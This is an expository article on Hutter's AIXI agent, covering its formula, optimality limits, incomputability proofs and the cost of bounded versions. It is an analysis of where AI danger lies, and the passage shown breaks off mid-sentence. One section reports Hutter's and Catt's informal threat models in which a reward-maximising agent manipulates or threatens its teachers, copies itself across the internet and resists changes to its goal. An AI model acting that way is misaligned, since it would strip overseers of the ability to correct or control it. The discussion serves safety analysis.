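# AIXI and universal agents: what an optimal but unrunnable planner shows about where AI danger lies

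## The AIXI formula and the question of what makes it dangerous

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over every environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, published it in 2000. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can run it, and the programs researchers have built directly from it have solved only small problems. It is still the standard formal picture of what a perfectly general planner would do.

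AIXI is built from older ideas. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, and in 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter joined Solomonoff's predictor to decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. He called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the predictor. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) set out the theory at length. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), adds the prerequisites and the results of the intervening two decades.

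AIXI comes up in discussions of AI risk because a machine that followed the formula would outplan any human opponent. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that the agent could solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an "intergalactic civilization" could. But the formula has been public for a quarter of a century without harming anyone, so the danger must depend on something more than the formula alone. Identifying what is missing requires knowing what the formula contains.

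### The agent loop

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from rewards. The agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$, and cycle $k+1$ begins. Rewards can be very sparse. In the chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all past actions and percepts, and a policy is a rule that maps each possible history to an action.

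A small game from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper by Shane Legg and Hutter, illustrates the loop. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. The player gets both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With heavily biased coins another guess may pay better, but the player can learn of the bias only from the history. The player therefore has to find out what kind of environment this is while collecting as much money as possible.

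If the player knew the environment exactly, it could in principle calculate the best action. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve the problem of driving a car. The rules of chess define the problem completely, so a computer could in principle try every line of play. Nobody has written down such complete rules for traffic, weather and pedestrians. AIXI is a proposed definition of the best action when the environment is unknown.

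### Building the formula

Prediction comes first. Take the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, uses as an illustration. The digits of π fit it, and so do the digits of the fraction 355/113. Both continue with a 2 and they part only at the eighth digit, where π has a 6 and the fraction a 9. Until then the data cannot decide between them. Solomonoff induction keeps both candidates, along with every other program whose output fits, and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves it. The number has a simple origin: if one feeds a computer random coin flips in place of a program, $2^{-\ell}$ is the chance that the flips spell out that particular program. The total weight behind a string $x$ is then

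$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, and the sum covers all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. These starting weights are the universal prior.

The shortest program in that sum contributes the most. Its length is closely related to the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs exactly $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$.

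Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns quickly. Suppose a source with computable probabilities $\mu$ emits an infinite stream of bits. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probability for each next bit and the true one is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source. That is about 0.35 per bit of description, so the sum is at most 347 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. On average, the predictor is therefore off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, however long the stream runs.

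Hutter extends passive prediction to action by letting the programs take actions as input. Each program $q$ now simulates a complete environment, reading the agent's actions and outputting percepts. The agent starts with all such programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because the programs are deterministic, this eliminates any program whose output would have differed from the percepts in the history, even once. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Environments with real randomness need no special treatment, since a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. The weighted mixture of remaining programs is AIXI's world model, which predicts what will follow from each action.

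Planning then uses expectimax, a search that alternates between taking the maximum over the agent's own actions and the average over the percepts that might come back. Chess programs use a close relative called minimax, which replaces the average with the opponent's best reply. The two operations must alternate in time order because the agent will see each cycle's percept before it chooses its next action. The search runs up to a horizon, the number of future steps considered. Legg and Hutter use the example of a playground slide to show why one step is too few. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but the ride down in the next cycle gives sixteen times the reward of resting for a cycle. An agent has to look two steps ahead to see that climbing is better, so one that looks only one step ahead rests forever.

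Put together, these pieces give the action that AIXI takes in cycle $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_k$ | the action to choose now, in cycle $k$ |
| $o_k r_k$ | the percept of cycle $k$: observation and reward |
| $m$ | the last cycle that counts, which sets the horizon |
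| $q$ | a program that simulates an environment |
| $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ | the percepts that the universal machine $U$ outputs when it runs $q$ on those actions |
| $\ell(q)$ | the length of $q$ in bits |
| $\sum_{o_k r_k}$ | a sum over every percept that could arrive in cycle $k$ |
| $\max_{a_m}$ | the value of the best action in cycle $m$ |
| $\arg\max_{a_k}$ | the action that achieves the highest value in cycle $k$ |

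The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that agree with the past and would also produce one particular future. The bracket holds the total reward in that future. The alternating maxima and sums work back from the final cycle to the present one. The formula omits the division that would make the weights add up to 1, because dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which option is best. The only free choices are the sets of possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$, the last cycle $m$, and how to break ties.

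### A worked example

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after normalising. The agent can take action A or action B.

| | 3-bit program (weight 0.8) | 5-bit program (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

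The agent picks B because its expected reward is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the alternative. It considers the environment in which B yields no reward 80 percent likely, because that environment is simpler, but B's larger reward in the other environment outweighs this.

With two cycles left and the same payoffs in each, the agent can use what it learns in the first cycle to choose its second action. Whichever action it tries first, the reward reveals which program is true. Opening with B is worth $0.8 \times (0 + 1) + 0.2 \times (5 + 5) = 2.8$, and opening with A is worth $0.8 \times (1 + 1) + 0.2 \times (0 + 5) = 2.6$. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance could do no better than B twice, for 2.0. The extra 0.8 is the value of being able to react, and it comes entirely from the alternation of maximum and average. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, because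 it tries something new whenever, under the formula, the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, states that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all environments weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, a policy made for that environment can do better. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this but adds that such a policy would probably do worse elsewhere.

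Legg and Hutter give an example in which the best choice is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets each note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot them if they say yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew, and AIXI is optimal in exactly that sense.

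The same idea yields a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions from psychology and AI and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy $\pi$, the Legg-Hutter measure, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that just keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions scores higher. AIXI has the top score, but this is not independent evidence of its abilities,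 because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising for that reason.

A high score is also weaker evidence of how well an agent would do in our own world than it seems. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determines almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Genewein and colleagues grant that a more specialised learner may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and they expect AIXI to outperform it only as the set of tasks broadens.

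The choice of the machine $U$ causes more serious trouble. $U$ is in effect a programming language, and program lengths depend on it. For prediction the choice matters little, because a program written for one machine can run on another through an interpreter of fixed length, so the number of extra errors has a fixed limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and add a trap environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose $U$ so that the trap gets nearly all the prior weight. While the agent conforms, the trap and the normal environment produce identical percepts, so no evidence ever counts against the trap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the construction's parameter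 set at 0.01, the agent assigns the trap a probability of about 99 percent throughout and expects less than 0.01 from deviating. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

The argument works because AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it never tries. This weakens the claims that AIXI is optimal. Measured with a different universal machine, AIXI's own Legg-Hutter score can fall arbitrarily close to the minimum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about the measure: for any environment, some universal machine makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance there. Hutter had earlier shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy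 has this property across the computable environments. *Universal Intelligence* had reported that AIXI approaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, but Leike and Hutter found that without further assumptions about $U$, this can't be guaranteed even for bandit problems, the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning.

These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make only a minor difference for highly capable agents. That may well be true, but no one has found a principled way to decide which machine is the natural one. Strictly speaking, the one-line formula therefore describes a family of agents, some of them brilliant and others kept from acting by unfounded beliefs. Even with infinite computing power, someone who knew only the formula would still have to choose a good one.

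### What a working planner needs

The argument that AIXI is dangerous rests on its goal, which is to maximise a reward signal that people would control in practice. In a 2012 article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society and asks whether it would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and whether it would be friendly or a psychopath. He thinks it would probably improve itself, since that would raise its future reward. Catt expects a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal to copy itself across the internet, remove threats to its plans and resist any change to its goal, because a changed goal would not serve the present one. These arguments are informal, and Hutter describes most of the topic as unexplored, but they give a coherent reason to fear an agent that plans this well.

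The robot in the story, however, begins with essentially no knowledge of our world. It would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and without a teacher, Hutter remarks, it "would simply run out of battery." Even with unlimited computation, AIXI needs experience, because its mixture over all programs becomes a useful model of this world only after its history has ruled out most of the programs that describe other worlds.

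Real planners also have finite hardware. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search with more compute fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. They attribute the gains to more efficient search, which comes from better prior assumptions, partial models that shrink the space of possibilities, heuristics, and trained estimates of how good a position is. One can sort what a working planner needs into four ingredients and ask what happens to each in AIXI.

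| Ingredient | In AIXI | In a planner that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | the one-line formula | code that finishes in time to act |
| Compute | without limit | a finite budget for training and running |
| World model | every program that fits the history | a learned, partial model of the relevant part of the world |
| Learned heuristics | none, because the search is exhaustive | trained shortcuts, such as a rule for promising moves or an estimate of a position's value |

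AIXI can do without heuristics, and can get its world model by simple elimination, only because it has unlimited compute. An agent with limited compute needs heuristics and another way to get a world model. The question about danger is therefore which of the four ingredients (the formula, compute, a world model or heuristics) would turn a harmless system into a dangerous one if it became available to someone who lacked it. The answer matters because the ingredients call for different precautions. A formula can be sent by email, whereas large amounts of compute require buildings full of chips. World models and heuristics come from training, which takes data as well as compute, and developers have some choice over what that data covers.

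Much of the confusion on this point comes from the word "algorithm", since "knowing the algorithm" can mean having a specification, which defines the best action, or having an efficient method, which finds a good action with a feasible amount of computation. Chess has long had a specification: search every line of play to the end and choose the move that does best against perfect replies. Any programmer can write this in a few lines, but running it would take far too much computation to play a game. Hutter presented AIXI as a specification. His 2000 paper explains in a footnote that by a "formal solution" he means a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the solution, and in 2012 he described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* calls such models "far from being a blueprint for a solution".

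Sources differ on how far AIXI's specification helps anyone find a practical method. Hutter's 2005 book claims that AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. Catt also draws a parallel with chess, where intractable exhaustive search paved the way for programs that play well. Genewein and colleagues prefer a comparison with thermodynamics, which sets limits for every engine but does not explain how to build a modern one. They add that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The chess parallel is weaker than it looks, because exhaustive search did not supply the pruning rules and position estimates that real chess programs needed. Finding those was part of the "purely computational" work that Hutter's claim leaves to be done.

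In modern AI, an "efficient method" can mean either a training method or a trained model. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it corresponds to the architecture and training procedure of a large language model (a system trained to predict text) rather than to the finished model. The training code is short compared with the finished model, which already contains a world model and heuristics acquired through compute and data. If an efficient training method needed little compute and data, publishing it would make the other ingredients easy to obtain, and knowledge of the algorithm would need guarding. If every such method needs enormous compute and experience to produce a capable agent, someone with only the code is closer to the position of someone with the AIXI formula than to that of someone with a trained system.

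## Proofs that AIXI cannot be computed, and what bounded versions cost

No computer could finish AIXI's calculation, whereas a large enough one would eventually finish an exhaustive search of chess. AIXI's world model depends on facts that no program can work out in general. Researchers have measured how far AIXI is from being computable, and they have defined bounded versions that a computer could run in principle. Those versions need too much computation to be practical for all but the smallest problems.

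### The halting problem inside the mixture

Solomonoff induction relies on $M(x)$, the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$. The obvious way to calculate it is to run every program briefly, then run each for longer, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to the total whenever a program $p$ has printed the required symbols. The total never falls, and it approaches the right value from below. The difficulty is that some programs that have not yet printed enough are just slow, while others will run forever without printing more. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

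A single slow program can overturn a prediction. Suppose the programs that have printed their next bit so far give a total weight of 0.020 to 0 and 0.010 to 1, while one 6-bit program, with a weight of 1/64 or about 0.016, is still running. If it ever prints a 1, the total for 1 rises to 0.026 and 1 becomes the more likely bit. There is no general way to find out how long to wait for it.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof that no program, however clever, can compute the weight $M(x)$ exactly. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that calls it and always prints whichever bit $M$ makes less likely. The weight of the second program's output would at least halve with every bit, so after 501 bits it would be at most $2^{-501}$. But the second program is also in the mixture, so if it is 500 bits long, it alone contributes $2^{-500}$ to that weight,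 which is a contradiction.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same trick to prove that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. One could then use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the program predicts, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from the prediction. This environment would be computable, so it would have some weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so after enough zeros it would expect a future reward below $w$ if it kept acting as predicted. But it would still give this environment a probability of at least $w$, and any other action in this environment brings the full reward from then on. Departing would therefore be worth at least $w$, so AIXI would depart, and the program would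 have computed the wrong action.

### How far beyond computable

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many layers of unbounded search they involve. Whether a program halts on a given input involves one layer, the search for a step at which it stops. Whether it halts on every input involves two, because that search must be repeated for each of infinitely many inputs.

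The level of computability that matters for AIXI is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nothing signals when it has settled. An ordinary computer cannot approximate a quantity that is not limit computable, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

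Solomonoff's predictions can be computed in the limit. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two quantities, and the estimates of both only rise as computation continues. The estimated ratio can move up or down, but it converges. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) determines the level of computability for several variants of the prior.

AIXI has a further problem because it must choose an action as well as estimate values. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 0.5. A program's estimates approach 0.5 at irregular speeds, so the action with the higher estimate can keep changing forever. Either action would do, but the program can never establish that they are tied, so its choice may never settle. Hutter wrote in 2007 that an algorithm exists whose outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action. The method works when one action is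 strictly better than the rest, but can fail when there is a tie.

Hutter's 2005 definition of infinite-horizon AIXI had a second defect. It counts reward only in futures that go on forever, but some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and then nothing forever. An agent following the 2005 definition chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with a recursive one that counts each reward as it arrives, which corrects the choice and makes the agent easier to approximate.

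Their 2015 paper's headline is that AIXI is not limit computable, and *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) repeats this, but the 2015 proofs are narrower. Under the original infinite-horizon definition, they show that for some universal machines no program's guesses can settle on AIXI's actions. Under the finite-lifetime and recursive definitions, they show that exact AIXI is at most one grade above limit computable, but the lower bounds for AIXI itself do not reach that high. The natural procedure fails there when actions tie in value, but nobody has shown that every procedure fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly states only that exact AIXI "may be" that hard.

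| Grade | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | finish with the right answer | an action within a fixed margin of the best, when the agent knows the environment's computable probabilities |
| Approachable from below | print guesses that only rise towards the answer | the total weight $M(x)$ |
| Limit computable | print guesses that settle, with no signal when they have | Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol |
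| Beyond limit computable | nothing that guarantees settling | AIXI's exact actions under the 2005 infinite-horizon definition, on some universal machines |

As the first row shows, planning to within a fixed margin of optimal is computable, though it may be slow, when the agent already knows the environment. AIXI is incomputable because it replaces the known environment with a mixture over all programs.

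### What "within ε of optimal" promises

A policy is ε-optimal if, after every possible history, its expected reward is less than a fixed margin ε below the best possible. Leike and Hutter's main positive result is that AIXI has limit-computable ε-optimal versions for every ε above zero, given either a finite lifetime or the recursive definition. The margin removes the problem of ties. A program can keep its current choice of action until another action's estimated value is clearly higher, which can no longer happen once the estimates have almost stopped changing. The margin can also shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent need lose very little reward.

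The result gives no time bound, however. For each history the guesses settle after some finite number of steps, but the program does not indicate when this has happened. Leike and Hutter describe such a program as an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and take a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, "which we do not know".

In some cases, no computable bound exists on the time needed to find an ε-optimal action. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine whose mixture gives substantial weight to a special environment. After a signal encoding a number $n$, the agent must choose between two actions. The first pays 1/2 forever. The second pays 1 forever if the $n$-th program in a list halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so an agent that is optimal to within 1/9 must choose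 correctly, which requires knowing whether the program halts. If anyone could calculate in advance how long to wait for an ε-optimal answer, they could solve the halting problem by waiting that long and looking at the action. The machine is contrived, like the ones behind AIXI's bad priors, but no theorem gives a useful time bound for a more natural one.

Variants of AIXI do somewhat better in theory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* favours reflective AIXI, which is built to reason about worlds that contain agents like itself, because it has a randomized anytime algorithm that doesn't need the margin ε. That algorithm also comes from a limit-computability result, so it too gives no indication of when to stop.

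### Penalising slow programs

Another remedy is to use a speed prior, which gives low probability to sequences that take a long time to compute. Programs that are still running after a long time can then have little effect on the predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduced a variant and proved that it predicts well whenever a polynomial-time method can estimate the true probabilities. A polynomial-time method is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual rough standard for a feasible computation.

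Filan and colleagues show that their version of the speed prior can be computed in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time. The doubly exponential function $2^{2^n}$ already exceeds $10^{308}$ at $n = 10$. For sequences that a polynomial-time program can generate, the time falls to exponential. Because the prior is computable, it avoids the halting problem, but a predictor that uses it to learn every efficiently computable pattern is not itself efficient.

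### AIXItl

Hutter named his bounded agent AIXItl after its limits on computation time per cycle ($t$) and program length ($l$). He first considered keeping AIXI's structure and restricting the mixture to short, fast environment programs. That agent would do at least as well as any brute-force planner of the same kind, but this guarantee is weak because, as he points out, a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

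AIXItl therefore searches over complete agents instead of environments. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the future reward it will obtain. AIXItl follows the program with the highest rating. A worthless program could win by outputting an enormous rating, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a mathematical proof that their ratings are never too high. Hutter sets out the procedure as follows.

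1. Write down every binary string of a chosen length $l_P$ and read each as a possible proof in a formal logic. Keep every program for which one of the strings is a valid proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Give each remaining program $t$ steps per cycle. If it has not answered by then, set its rating to zero for that cycle.
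4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

The true expected reward in step 1 is incomputable, but the method needs only a proof that the rating is below it. Programs can approximate that reward from below, just as they can approximate $M(x)$, so there are provable underestimates arbitrarily close to the true value.

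Hutter proves that AIXItl can justify at least as high a rating as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its ratings are honest. If a program of length $l$ can outperform humans in time $t$ and has such a proof, AIXItl will match it. Anyone who can program could write AIXItl, and its code is very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits.

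The computation time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, because the agent may have to run every program up to length $l$ for $t$ steps. A limit of 1,000 bits, the size of one long sentence of ordinary text (125 characters), permits roughly $10^{301}$ programs. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need $10^{283}$ seconds to give each program one step, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. In one second, the same computer could give one step to every program of up to about 59 bits, or seven characters.

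The setup in step 1 usually takes even longer. It needs on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program because it has to include a description of it. With proofs of 10,000 bits, the setup takes about $10^{3018}$ steps. Hutter acknowledges that this one-time setup limits the practical significance of the bound on computation time per cycle.

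He also lists other limitations. AIXItl never considers a program that acts well if the proof that it doesn't overestimate its expected reward is too long or doesn't exist. AIXItl may also switch programs partway through a strategy, and the new program may be unable to work out the purpose of the earlier actions.

Hutter's example of encrypted messages shows that AIXI's definition ignores computation time. RSA is a widely used cipher that anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a published number. The rule for decrypting is short (factor the number, then apply a formula), so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, even though factoring is extremely slow. AIXItl has limited computation time, and Hutter concludes that no practical setup period would be long enough for it to find the factors. He regards the separation of learning efficiency from computing efficiency as one of the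 insights that made an elegant theory possible. It also means that the theory's guarantees about how fast AIXI learns don't cover how long a computer would need.

### Costs hidden in constants

Two related algorithms seem at first to avoid these computing demands. The first is Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring, where one multiplication confirms the answer. If nobody knows which of two methods is faster, one can alternate between them and stop when either succeeds, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all programs, giving each program $p$ a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time and checking every answer that appears.

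If program $p$ would solve the problem in a given time, Levin search needs at most $2^{\ell(p)}$ times as long, including the time for checking. This factor does not depend on the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how their running time grows with input size, ignoring constant factors, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the best program anyone will ever find. But if the best program is 100 bits long, the constant is about $10^{30}$. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, calls the method inapplicable in this form for that reason. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) also stresses that the usual notion of an optimal search algorithm ignores constant factors completely. He infers that people must have some built-in way of guessing that is fairly efficient and general.

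The second is an algorithm from Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. It removes the large multiplying factor and handles problems whose answers are slow to check. One starts with any correct but slow program for a problem. Three processes then run side by side. The first uses 10 percent of the computing time to go through all possible proofs, looking for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. The second uses another 10 percent to calculate those time limits for the input at hand. The third uses the remaining 80 percent to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit. For any provably correct program $p$ whose running time on input $x$ is provably at most $t_p(x)$, the total time is at most

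$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ are constants that do not depend on the input.

Suppose, for instance, that there is an undiscovered, much faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers. Hutter's algorithm would already multiply large enough tables within a factor of 5 of that method's speed. How large the tables must be depends on the additive constant $c_p$, which Hutter estimates at roughly $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest proof about $p$. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, this comes to about $10^{309}$ steps. The other constant, $d_p$, also grows exponentially, with the length of the program and of its time limit. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning about notation that hides constants, in which $10^{42}$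 counts as the same as 1. He also notes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, which include most of what people would want a general agent to do.

These figures apply only to particular search procedures. *The program is still there* (2026) describes Levin's bound as the canonical upper bound on the computation needed to find a program, so a better search may find the same program much sooner, and some have. Schmidhuber's practical variants of Levin search depend on a well-chosen programming language, training problems of increasing difficulty, and the reuse of subroutines from earlier solutions. Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could also reduce his constants. Unlike brute force, these methods save computation by using knowledge about which programs or proofs are worth trying first.

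### The cost of planning alone

Even with a perfect world model, AIXI would still have to search through possible futures by expectimax. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) state that a naive search over $m$ cycles takes on the order of $(|\mathcal{A}| \cdot |\mathcal{X}|)^m$ steps, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible percepts. The search takes this many steps because every combination of action and percept opens a new branch.

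The test problems used by Veness and colleagues include a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. An action takes 2 bits to encode, an observation 16 and a reward 8, or 26 bits per cycle. Looking four cycles ahead therefore gives $2^{26 \times 4} = 2^{104}$ branches, about $2 \times 10^{31}$. The same calculation for some of the other games, with the encodings and horizons they chose, gives these figures.

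| Problem | Bits per cycle | Horizon | Branches | Time at a billion branches a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker with three cards | 8 | 2 | 65,536 | under a thousandth of a second |
| Corridor with four cells | 3 | 10 | about $10^9$ | about a second |
| Pac-Man with limited sight | 26 | 4 | about $2 \times 10^{31}$ | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ years |
| Noughts and crosses | 25 | 9 | about $5 \times 10^{67}$ | about $2 \times 10^{51}$ years |

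These times are for a single decision. Four moves is also a very short horizon for Pac-Man, where the player has to cross a maze of 17 by 17 cells.

A computer can search the whole game of noughts and crosses in moments, since there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. The figure in the last row is far larger because it counts every percept that the encoding allows, including boards that could never follow from the last move. A planner that knows the rules can skip those branches. AIXI cannot exclude them outright, because some program in its mixture produces any given finite series of percepts, so every branch keeps some weight. Most of the planning computation in this game is therefore needed only because AIXI doesn't start with the rules. In Pac-Man, knowing the rules would also remove many branches, but the ghosts' random movements and the unseen food would leave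 many more futures than in noughts and crosses. Veness and colleagues avoided the full search by sampling a few hundred possible futures per decision.

In a direct implementation of the formula, the computation for prediction and planning multiplies, because every branch of the plan needs a probability from the mixture. With environment programs of up to 1,000 bits and four-step planning in Pac-Man, one decision would take more than $10^{332}$ program runs. AIXItl avoids this multiplication by leaving the planning to its candidate programs, but each program must plan within $t$ computation steps, so it cannot use brute force either.

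### Why adding compute does not help

More computing power doesn't help compute AIXI as Hutter defined it, because the obstacle is the halting problem, which a faster computer can't solve either. A faster computer does find a good answer sooner for the ε-optimal versions, but its owner still can't tell whether it has found one.

The bounded versions improve with more compute, but only slightly. A computer a million times faster would let AIXItl consider programs 20 bits longer, since $2^{20}$ is about a million, and 20 bits is two and a half characters of text. The same speedup would not let full expectimax look even one cycle further ahead in Pac-Man, because each additional cycle multiplies the work by $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but such growth extends an exponential search by only a few steps.

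Someone with the AIXI formula and the largest computer on Earth would still have no way to pick out promising programs and futures without examining nearly all of them.

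## Proofs about what a computable general agent must contain

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that a program able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must itself have roughly that complexity. A predictor that a computer can run therefore cannot be both as short as AIXI's formula and nearly as general. The proof covers only prediction, which is half of AIXI's task.

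### Legg's theorem

Legg considers programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and always finish with a guess at the next one. Such a predictor learns a sequence if its mistakes eventually stop, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Legg sets no limit on time, memory or data, and measures only the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(p)$.

For any computable predictor $p$, one can write a program that prints an endless sequence in which $p$ guesses every bit wrong. At each step, the program runs $p$ on the bits printed so far and prints the opposite of its guess. Suppose $p$ first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The program prints 1, so $p$ guesses 1 next, and the program prints 0. Continuing this way produces 101010…, which is an easy pattern to predict, but $p$ gets every bit wrong.

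The program consists of $p$ and a short loop that flips its guesses. The sequence it prints, $\omega$, is therefore at most a fixed number of bits $c$ more complex than $p$. Now suppose $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits. It cannot learn $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be above $n$, and

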